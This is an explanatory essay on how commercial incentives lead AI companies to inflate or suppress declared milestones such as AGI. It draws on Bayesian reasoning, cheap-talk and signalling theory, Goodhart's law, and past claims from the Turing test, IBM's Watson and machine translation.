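# How commercial incentives distort declared AI milestones

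## What is a declared AI milestone, and who gains when one is declared?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on a new model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Just over four months earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had rewritten the contract that tied money to the term. When someone asked Brockman whether he was making a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

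AI companies often declare milestones. In response, investors buy shares and officials decide whether a new rule is urgent. Since money can depend on whether and when a company declares a milestone, the people who know most about a system are seldom neutral about how to describe it.

### The terms

A declared milestone is a public statement that an AI system has reached a named level of ability. The level can be a word, such as AGI, or a number. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in the opening paragraph of *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model in the September briefing. A forecast doesn't qualify. In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an Amazon Web Services conference that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to the paraphrase in Business Standard's *AI progress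 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). His claim was about future models and committed him to no particular result.

Inflation means declaring a milestone that the system has not reached, or describing a result as more than it is. For example, a firm might test a translation model on hotel bookings and then advertise human-level translation. Suppression means keeping quiet about a milestone the system has reached, playing the result down, or avoiding the test that would reveal it. A laboratory might suspect that its model can break into well-defended networks and delay the evaluation until after the launch. Suppression is much harder for outsiders to detect because it doesn't require anyone to make a false statement.

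A trigger is a milestone to which a contract, law or plan attaches a consequence. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published, the trigger was verification of AGI by a panel of independent experts, which would end its revenue-sharing arrangement with OpenAI. Developers also write triggers into their safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie named capability levels to safeguards. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

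A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, for example, is meant to test whether a model can reason about situations that are new to it (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). A held-out test set is a set of benchmark tasks that the organisers keep secret from the people who build the systems. Schools keep exam papers secret for the same reason, because a pupil who has seen the answers can score full marks and still fail the next question of the same type.

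A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets the model's memory, tools and number of attempts, much as exam rules set whether candidates can use notes or a calculator. The choice of harness can change a score substantially. According to Forlini, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an enhanced harness and 66% with the standard one. Both scores are far above the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous best model, but only the first supports the claim of a nearly perfect score.

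AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which humans or how much work counts as "most". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has collected some of the alternatives. One, from discussions of international security in 1997, required systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with five levels, the lowest of which, "Emerging", requires only that a system match unskilled humans. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, described an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI under which AGI also had to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors.

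Definitions also change when people repeat them. Forlini gives OpenAI's former definition as a system that can do all economically valuable work as well as humans or better. That is stricter than the Charter about breadth, since it requires "all" such work instead of "most", but more lenient about performance, since a system would only have to equal humans. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

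### Ability, measurement and announcement

People discussing AI milestones tend to conflate three things that may not match: the ability (what a system can do in use), the measurement (what testers found with a particular test under particular conditions) and the announcement (what somebody chose to tell the public).

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were more than 30 percentage points apart, although the tasks were the same. Both scores are genuine, but one measures the model with a good deal of help in managing the task, and the other measures it under conditions closer to those its rivals faced. Even a perfect score would be limited evidence of ability. An expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* said that a high score "can establish strong performance on that benchmark", but that it cannot by itself establish that a system belongs to a fundamentally different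 category of intelligence.

The gap between measurement and announcement is easier to see in the results a company leaves out. OpenAI has its own benchmark of economically valuable work, GDPval, which matches the wording of the Charter about as closely as any test does. TechRepublic pointed out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that the launch materials for Astra did not include it, so the case for AGI rested on a collection of specialised benchmarks. The omission doesn't undermine the scores that OpenAI did publish. The GDPval result may have been disappointing or not ready, or the company may no longer think much of the test, but an outsider can't tell which.

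Commercial pressure can act before a test, when the developer chooses the benchmark and harness and decides how hard to try, and after it, when the developer chooses which numbers to lead with in the announcement. A false milestone does not prove bad faith, however, because a company can honestly report a poor measurement.

### Who gains and who loses

The largest sums are at stake for the developers. In November 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that a private placement brought in another $26 billion and that the market valued the company at about $2 trillion. Anthropic also had nearly $900 billion in commitments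 to buy computing power, which it must pay for out of future revenue or further borrowing and fundraising. Its chief executive and six co-founders together held about 10 percent of the company, nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a one percent move in the share price changed the value of their holdings by roughly $1.5 billion. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price and lost over two fifths of that gain within the day. A change in investors' opinion can therefore be worth billions of dollars to a developer and its founders, though none of this shows that Anthropic exaggerated anything.

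OpenAI was in a similar position. That autumn, Brockman said that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 and that businesses now supplied most of its revenue (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026). The audience for an announcement like September's therefore includes future shareholders as well as the managers who decide which company's model to buy.

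Suppliers have their own reasons to declare milestones on a developer's behalf. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI". Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang went on to put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent. Within days of the interview's release, he also said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for their models' work. Jacobs, in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (2026), noted the tension between the two remarks, though they are consistent as sales talk.

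After the Astra launch, Huang again declared that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. Nvidia also gains as an investor, since it took part in Anthropic's private placement, as did the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

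A partner's incentives depend on its contract. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft stood to lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, and possibly some research rights, once the panel verified AGI, which gave it a reason to prefer that nobody declare the milestone. But Microsoft also held about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at approximately $135 billion, and shareholders benefit from excitement about a company's progress. The amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced in April removed Microsoft's reason to oppose a declaration but left its interest as a shareholder. It made the revenue payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

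Firms bound by regulation or by their own safety frameworks can lose money when they reach certain milestones. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after judging that the model's cyber capabilities could reach the critical level, and that it restricted the strongest of those capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Delay and restricted access reduce sales, which gives a firm reason to hope that its model falls just short of the milestone. OpenAI declared the level anyway, which suggests that commercial interest alone doesn't decide what firms declare, although presenting a model as too capable for general release also helps to advertise it.

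The press mostly gains from bold claims, and it publishes quickly. Fortune corrected its story on the Astra launch the same day because it had named the wrong cybersecurity benchmark. The next day, it clarified what Astra had achieved on ARC-AGI-3 and under which test conditions. Fortune deserves credit for both notes, but readers who saw only the first version had no reason to come back for them.

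The table lists these interests, along with those of prize competitors and benchmark makers. The last column shows the direction of the financial incentive and does not describe what any particular firm has done.

| Who | What a declaration brings | What a declaration can cost | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers seeking capital or customers | A higher valuation, easier fundraising, more sales | Disappointment if the product falls short | Inflation |
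| Partners with contract rights | A rise in the value of any shares they hold | Rights or payments that end at the milestone | Suppression where rights end; inflation where they hold shares |
| Chip suppliers | Larger orders, gains on stakes in developers | Little, unless buyers later cut back | Inflation |
| Prize competitors | Prize money, reputation, job offers | Disqualification if judges find a fault | Inflation |
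| Regulated firms | Some publicity | Delay, extra safeguards, official scrutiny | Suppression |
| Benchmark makers | Attention when a famous model sets a record | A test with nothing left to measure once models reach the top score | Inflation of what the test shows; suppression of the news that models have outgrown it |
| News media | Readers | Corrections, some loss of trust | Mostly inflation |

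One company can sit in several rows at once. OpenAI wanted customers to see Astra as the start of an era, and it also had reason to want Astra below the critical level in its own safety framework. A reader who assumes that AI companies always exaggerate will therefore miss some of the most important cases. It helps more to ask what happens to the speaker if people believe the claim.

### Why outsiders rely on milestones

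It would be better to observe the ability directly, but few people can, because the models run on the developers' computers, serious testing is expensive, and access before release largely depends on the developer's consent. Constantin noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) that the American government's review of new models is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. According to Forlini, Brockman declined to elaborate when reporters asked him what the American process involved.

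Governments, funders and safety researchers make conditional plans of the form "when X happens, do Y". A ministry might require outside audits once models can carry out cyberattacks unaided, or a foundation might hold back a grant programme until AI can run experiments. Such plans are politically useful because people who disagree about when X will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. An official who thinks AGI is thirty years away gives up little by signing a rule that takes effect only when it arrives. But these plans depend on accurate information about X, and distorted information makes planners act too early or too late.

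An inflated milestone could trigger a pledge in OpenAI's Charter too early. To avoid a dangerous race, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Suppose a rival laboratory that fits the description is short of money and presents a score from a specially built harness as evidence that AGI is near. If OpenAI believed the claim, it would give up its own research and send its staff to a project that is still years from AGI, while less careful competitors carried on.

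People could act too late on the critical level in cybersecurity, which means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's safeguards came into force because the company tested for this ability and reported that Astra had it. A developer that ran a half-hearted test could wrongly announce that its model fell below the line and release it with every capability switched on. Hospitals and power companies that had planned to tighten their defences once such a model existed would then learn of it only when somebody used it against them.

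These errors are rarely equally harmful. Let p be the probability that a system has reached the milestone, C the harm from acting if it has not, and L the harm from waiting if it has. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C from acting and p × L from waiting, so acting is better whenever p is greater than C / (C + L). If C and L are equal, a planner should wait until the milestone is more likely than not. If waiting would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the planner should act whenever p is above 10 percent. Inflation does harm when it pushes the planner's estimate of p above the threshold although the true state of the technology doesn't warrant it, and suppression does harm when it keeps the estimate below the threshold although the technology warrants action. A planner with a 10 percent threshold will accept many false alarms and has more to fear from a developer that stays silent than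 from one that exaggerates.

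## How much should a company's own announcement change your mind?

OpenAI profits when people believe in AGI, so it would be a mistake to take an announcement like Brockman's at face value. It would also be a mistake to ignore it, because a statement from an interested party is still evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the party would make the same statement if it were false.

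### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the belief that a person should hold after seeing new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. Milgrom (1981) calls evidence with a ratio of 1 neutral in *Good News and Bad News*, an economic study of how people should interpret such evidence.

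In this invented example, a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new model can do a junior accountant's job unaided, and no money depends on the answer. If the model can do the job, the probability that the company announces it is 0.9. If the model can't, the probability is still 0.3, because the company's engineers sometimes misread their own tests. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so an announcement moves the reader's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

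Now suppose a funding round depends on the announcement, and the temptation doubles the probability of a false declaration to 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the reader's belief rises only to about 14%. The company announces real successes as often as before, but the reader has more trouble telling them from failures.

An outside check can change your belief much more. If independent testers pass true claims 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the 25% probability to 75%. Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 contract gave an expert panel this kind of role. Multiplying by the testers' ratio is valid only if their mistakes are independent of the company's. Testers who rely on the company's records will tend to repeat its errors. Similarly, ten newspapers that print the same press release count as one piece of evidence.

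The same arithmetic works for silence. The company with nothing at stake stays silent with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so its silence lowers the reader's belief from 10% to about 1.6%. Another company might lose by declaring, perhaps because a law imposes extra duties on models above that level. If it stays silent with probability 0.7 when the claim is true and 0.98 when it is false, its silence lowers belief only to about 7%, so the reader learns very little.

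| Company | Declares if true | Declares if false | Belief after a declaration | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Gains by declaring | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Loses by declaring | 0.3 | 0.02 | 63% | 7% |

A company's declaration is the strongest evidence in the table when it hurts the company, because the company would almost never make such a declaration falsely. OpenAI's statement that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity seems to be an example, except that it also has value as publicity. If that value raised the probability of a false declaration from 0.02 to 0.1, the likelihood ratio would drop from 15 to 3, and the statement would be no stronger evidence than one from a company with nothing at stake.

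### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied when a speaker's interests make a statement worthless. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models where speakers can say anything and models where they can keep quiet but can't lie.

Cheap talk is a statement that has the same direct consequences for the speaker whether it is true or false. Calling a model "AGI" comes close, because nobody can prove the speaker wrong. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that communication is more informative when their interests are more alike.

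Suppose that a model's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the company wants customers to think the model is 10 points better than it is. Exact figures are useless, because customers would subtract 10 points and the company would then add more. But the words "basic" and "advanced" can still inform customers if the dividing line is at 30. Customers who hear "basic" guess 15, the middle of the lower range, and customers who hear "advanced" guess 65. A company with a model at 20 would like them to guess 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the company admits that the model is basic. If it wanted the model to look 25 or more points better than it is, no dividing line would work and customers would learn nothing.

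A company about to sell shares usually wants to look as capable as possible, so its announcement shouldn't change your mind unless something restrains it, such as customers who would cancel if the product disappointed them. But dismissing all cheap talk would be a mistake. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the assumption that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the assumption that it is never credible.

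Field evidence suggests that a statement can be informative even when anyone could make it. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) examined millions of online bargaining interactions in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Any seller can type a round number, but buyers can still take it as a sign that the seller is in a hurry, because a patient seller doesn't want to attract low offers. By the same reasoning, a developer that says its model can't yet handle legal work is fairly credible if it wants lawyers' business and has no other reason to look weak.

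A costly signal is an act that is worth its cost only to someone whose claim is true. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic model, in which employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In its numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, and each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer pays all workers what they are worth. The same is true for any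 requirement between 1 and 2 units. Below 1 everybody studies, and above 2 nobody does.

A step a company takes to support its claim is good evidence if it would hurt a developer whose model falls short much more than one whose model works. A lavish launch event costs the same whatever the model can do, so it shows only that the company has money. Unrestricted access for hostile testers is a better signal because a developer whose model will fail in front of them has much more to lose. Spence also points out that people who come to a market repeatedly can build a reputation for honesty instead of relying on such signals. AI developers make announcements repeatedly, but their reputation is a weaker safeguard when one announcement comes just before a share sale worth billions.

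### When silence is bad news

In the other family of models, speakers can't lie, and their silence is informative. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore discloses how many there are, a result economists call unravelling. Milgrom gets the same result with a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

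Unravelling depends on several conditions that AI announcements often fail to meet, so a company's silence doesn't necessarily mean it failed. If unravelling were complete, a company would always announce a real success, and silence would cut the reader's belief in one to zero. OpenAI left its own benchmark, GDPval, out of the Astra launch materials, but it would be too hasty to assume from this that the result was terrible.

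Somebody has to be able to check the claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A score that outsiders measured on a held-out test is like the diamond's weight, and a claim of "AGI" is like the boast. Readers also have to know that the company has the information. Milgrom assumes the buyer can detect any withholding, but outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run.

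Grossman says the result also fails when disclosure has significant drawbacks. Publishing the details of a cyberattack test, for instance, could help attackers. The buyer must also be able to take in everything the seller discloses. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller can report just the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, which is a sensible way to read a launch page with a dozen benchmark scores.

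Silence suggests a weak model only if the company also wants to look good and readers know that it does. If readers know that a company gains by looking weak, they should suspect that its silence hides a strong model. If they can't tell whether it gains by looking strong or weak, they have no obvious worst case to assume.

When a claim is impractical to check, Grossman suggests a warranty on something easier to observe. A client can't judge a lawyer's skill, but can understand an offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. A developer that charged only for tasks its agent completed would be making a similar offer. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more often.

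### When the test becomes the target

The outside check in the worked example falsely passed only 10% of failures, but that rate can rise once companies start trying to pass. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point in 1975, that statistical regularities break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The AI examples below are illustrations and don't come from that paper.

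In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also favors lucky ones. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model and announces the best score. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the spread of the scores, and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 10 points above average is likely to be only about 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. Readers can still correct for it with Bayes' rule, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat.

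In the extremal variant, scores fall outside the range where people have seen the measure work. Among human candidates, high marks in a law exam may go with skill at advising clients, because both take years of practice. A model trained on most published legal texts might beat every human candidate, and nobody has seen what marks that high imply about advising clients.

A causal failure happens when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, better models might tend to write longer answers, and human raters might come to favour length. A developer that then trained its model to write longer answers would get better ratings without improving the model's reasoning.

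The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Similarly, if investors promised money to the laboratory with the best benchmark score, a laboratory could win it by training its model on leaked test questions so that it memorised the answers. This variant matters most for announcements because developers know which scores investors look at.

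Pushing a measure too hard may be useless, or it may damage the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that which of these happens depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal. In the worked example, if companies learned to get 45% of false claims past the testers, the ratio for a pass would fall from 9 to 2, and a pass would raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 25% to only 40%.

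### The weak point of the method

The main limit is that the probabilities are guesses about motives. Two readers might both start at 10% and agree that the company would announce a real milestone with probability 0.9. A reader who trusts the company might put the probability that it would announce a milestone it hadn't reached at 0.1 and finish at 50%, while a reader who thinks it would say anything for money might put it at 0.9 and, with equally correct arithmetic, stay at 10%. The cynical reader will never learn anything from the company's announcements, however many turn out to be true, unless that reader revises the estimate of how likely a false one is.

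Outsiders can judge a company's announcement partly by how many of its earlier claims survived checking. But there are few comparable claims, and incentives change. For example, Microsoft lost its reason to oppose an AGI declaration when the contract was amended in April 2026. It also helps to write the probabilities down before the announcement, when people are less tempted to choose numbers that give the answer they want.

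Sometimes the guess about how far money influenced the company doesn't affect the decision. A planner who should act whenever the probability is above 10% will act at 14% as well as at 25%. If the threshold is 20%, the guess determines whether to act, so the planner should wait for the outside check if there is time.

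## What became of earlier claims that AI had reached a milestone?

Older claims can help readers judge new announcements because other people have had years to check them. Three famous claims proved weaker than announced: that a chatbot had passed the Turing test, that IBM's Watson would transform cancer care, and that Microsoft's software translated as well as professionals. Two others, about chess and Go, held up. These five cases show where the exaggeration came in, but they are too few and too famous to show how often AI milestones turn out to be false.

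### Eugene Goostman and the Turing test

In June 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman became the first to pass the Turing test, according to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). In the usual form of the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Reading's event took place at the Royal Society in London. Five programs competed, and 30 judges held a series of five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time. Under the organisers' rule, a program passed if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time. Ten of the 30 judges mistook Goostman for a human, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Nine would have been exactly 30%, which was not enough to pass.

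Luck matters a lot with so few judges. If each of the five programs fooled 25% of judges in the long run, each would have about a 20% chance of fooling ten or more out of 30, and the chance that at least one of the five would do so is about 67%.

The programmers had also presented Goostman as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute strange replies to his age or his English. Vladimir Veselov, one of the developers, said the boy's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything".

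The developers won a prize, and the university gained national news coverage. Veselov hoped the result would increase interest in AI and chatbots. These rewards are small compared with the proceeds of a share sale, which suggests that people will inflate a milestone even without billions of dollars at stake.

Critics objected within days, and the weakest point was the 30% pass mark. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game in which an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman by their written answers. He then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. The 30% figure comes from a different passage, where Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He didn't offer this forecast as a pass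 mark. A critique in The Conversation also contrasted Turing's original criterion with the 30% rule.

Eleven years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported a much stronger result. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games in which an interrogator talked to a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. A machine indistinguishable from a human would be chosen in half of these games. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, ran the study with students in San Diego and repeated it with paid participants from the online platform Prolific. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

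| System | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA is a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen included it because a machine passes this test when judges can't tell it from a human, and careless judges would let any machine pass. The judges usually recognised ELIZA as a machine, so they were paying at least some attention.

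ELIZA's score also shows how low Reading's 30% pass mark was. Among the Prolific participants, this 1960s program came within three points of it, though the comparison is rough because the two events had different judges and rules. GPT-4.5 without a persona would have passed by Reading's rule, although the students correctly identified it as the machine 72% of the time.

The persona was a set of instructions telling the model to write like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. This resembles the Goostman trick, except that the new character was fluent in American English and couldn't blame its mistakes on a second language. Jones and Bergen argue that it makes little difference whether the model or the prompt writer gets the credit, since developers could train a model to behave this way by default. That seems right if the question is whether machines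 can pass as people. Still, the same model scored 73% with this page of instructions and 36% without it.

Jones and Bergen say the Turing test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly measure intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Experts given an hour might be better at identifying the AI than students given five minutes.

### IBM's Watson

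In 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in front of 15 million viewers (IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*). Watson first identified the kind of answer each clue required, such as a city or a novelist. It then searched a large store of text for candidate answers and scored each one against many kinds of evidence, such as whether the dates fitted. A formula that engineers had tuned on old clues combined these scores into a confidence level, and Watson buzzed in only when that level was high enough.

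Watson's win on Jeopardy! was real. It had not seen the clues before, the show's ordinary scoring applied, and it finished with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. It could press the buzzer faster than a human, but that only helps a player who knows the answers. It also made some odd mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" to a question about American cities. A few mistakes like that are tolerable in a quiz but not in medicine.

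IBM then took the Watson name into medicine with a product called Watson for Oncology. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American republished, reports that one sales representative claimed the product could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. But its recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the system how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. The software searched the medical literature only to find studies that supported the doctors' choices.

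Most of the research on the product measured how often it agreed with local doctors. Agreement reached 96% for some cancers in some countries but was about 33% at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy the product. Neither figure measures whether patients did better. Since the recommendations were the New York doctors' preferences, high agreement mainly shows that doctors elsewhere treat patients as the New York doctors do. STAT found no independent study of whether the product worked. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who wrote a book on AI in health care, said a clinical trial would be "too risky" for IBM because a poor result would hurt the whole company.

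IBM had a lot to gain, because its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row and it valued the health care market at $200 billion. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many products they bought. Because the fee didn't depend on how well the patients did, it wasn't the kind of warranty that Grossman recommends for claims that buyers can't check.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had a project with IBM that was separate from Watson for Oncology. *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) reported that the hospital spent $62.1 million on a system that it never put into clinical use. Almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without board approval, according to CIO. Auditors reviewed the project's contracts and purchasing, and they warned readers not to take their findings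 as an opinion on whether the system worked. IBM insisted that the hospital could probably have deployed it.

Better evidence about the technology comes from the project's leader, Lynda Chin, who told STAT that her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to read medical records. Unlike *Jeopardy!* clues, which are clean sentences with known answers, the records were full of abbreviations, errors and shorthand. Chin said Watson also never had access to data from enough patients to find new patterns in how they responded to treatment.

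More damaging evidence came out in 2018, when STAT obtained internal IBM presentations from the previous summer. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* quotes their finding of "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's specialists and customers had identified while the company was promoting the product. The presentations attributed the errors largely to Watson's training on a small number of invented patients. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that no patients were harmed.

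Some hospitals did find Watson for Oncology useful. A manager in Thailand told STAT that it was especially valuable at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. A New York specialist's opinion is useful to a general doctor in Ulaanbaatar, and IBM could have sold the product honestly on that basis. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall* reports that IBM spent $4 billion buying companies for its health division. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

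### Microsoft and "human parity" in translation

Microsoft's claim was much more careful. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that the company's system matched professional translators on a standard set of news stories and did significantly better than amateurs. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human raters' scores for the system's translations and for the professionals' translations.

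This definition has the same weakness as the Turing test, because a test that is bad at detecting differences makes parity easier to reach. Suppose raters prefer the human translation 60% of the time. The testers could announce parity if 30 comparisons split 18 to 12, since that could easily be due to chance, but not if 300 comparisons split 180 to 120. Even a large test can miss a real difference if its design hides the machine's errors from the raters.

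Microsoft sells translation services and its competitors were making claims of their own, so a research team that could announce parity with human translation had an obvious commercial reason to do so. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) lists Google's 2016 claim to be "bridging the gap between human and machine translation" and the translation company SDL's claim to have "cracked" Russian-to-English with "near perfect" quality.

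But Microsoft also published its data, so outsiders could repeat the comparison. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents. The translators judged adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well), and they preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents. For example, a machine that translates one sentence at a time might spell a politician's name in two ways. Each sentence looks fine alone, but a reader of the full article would think there were two politicians.

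Toral and colleagues found that professional translators agreed with each other more often than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. They also found that many of the "Chinese" sentences in the test had been translated from English. Such sentences tend to be simpler than original Chinese and easier to translate back into English. When the researchers used only sentences originally written in Chinese, the evidence for parity disappeared.

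None of this implies that Microsoft's researchers were dishonest. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) attributes the parity finding to weaknesses in an evaluation design that the field then regarded as best practice. It recommends testing with professional raters, whole documents and original source texts. The criticism also applied to newer systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators clearly preferred human translations to those systems' output, although crowd workers' ratings had produced a different ranking.

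### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Both companies wanted publicity at least as much as IBM wanted to sell Watson for Oncology to hospitals, so a commercial motive alone doesn't mean that a claim will fail.

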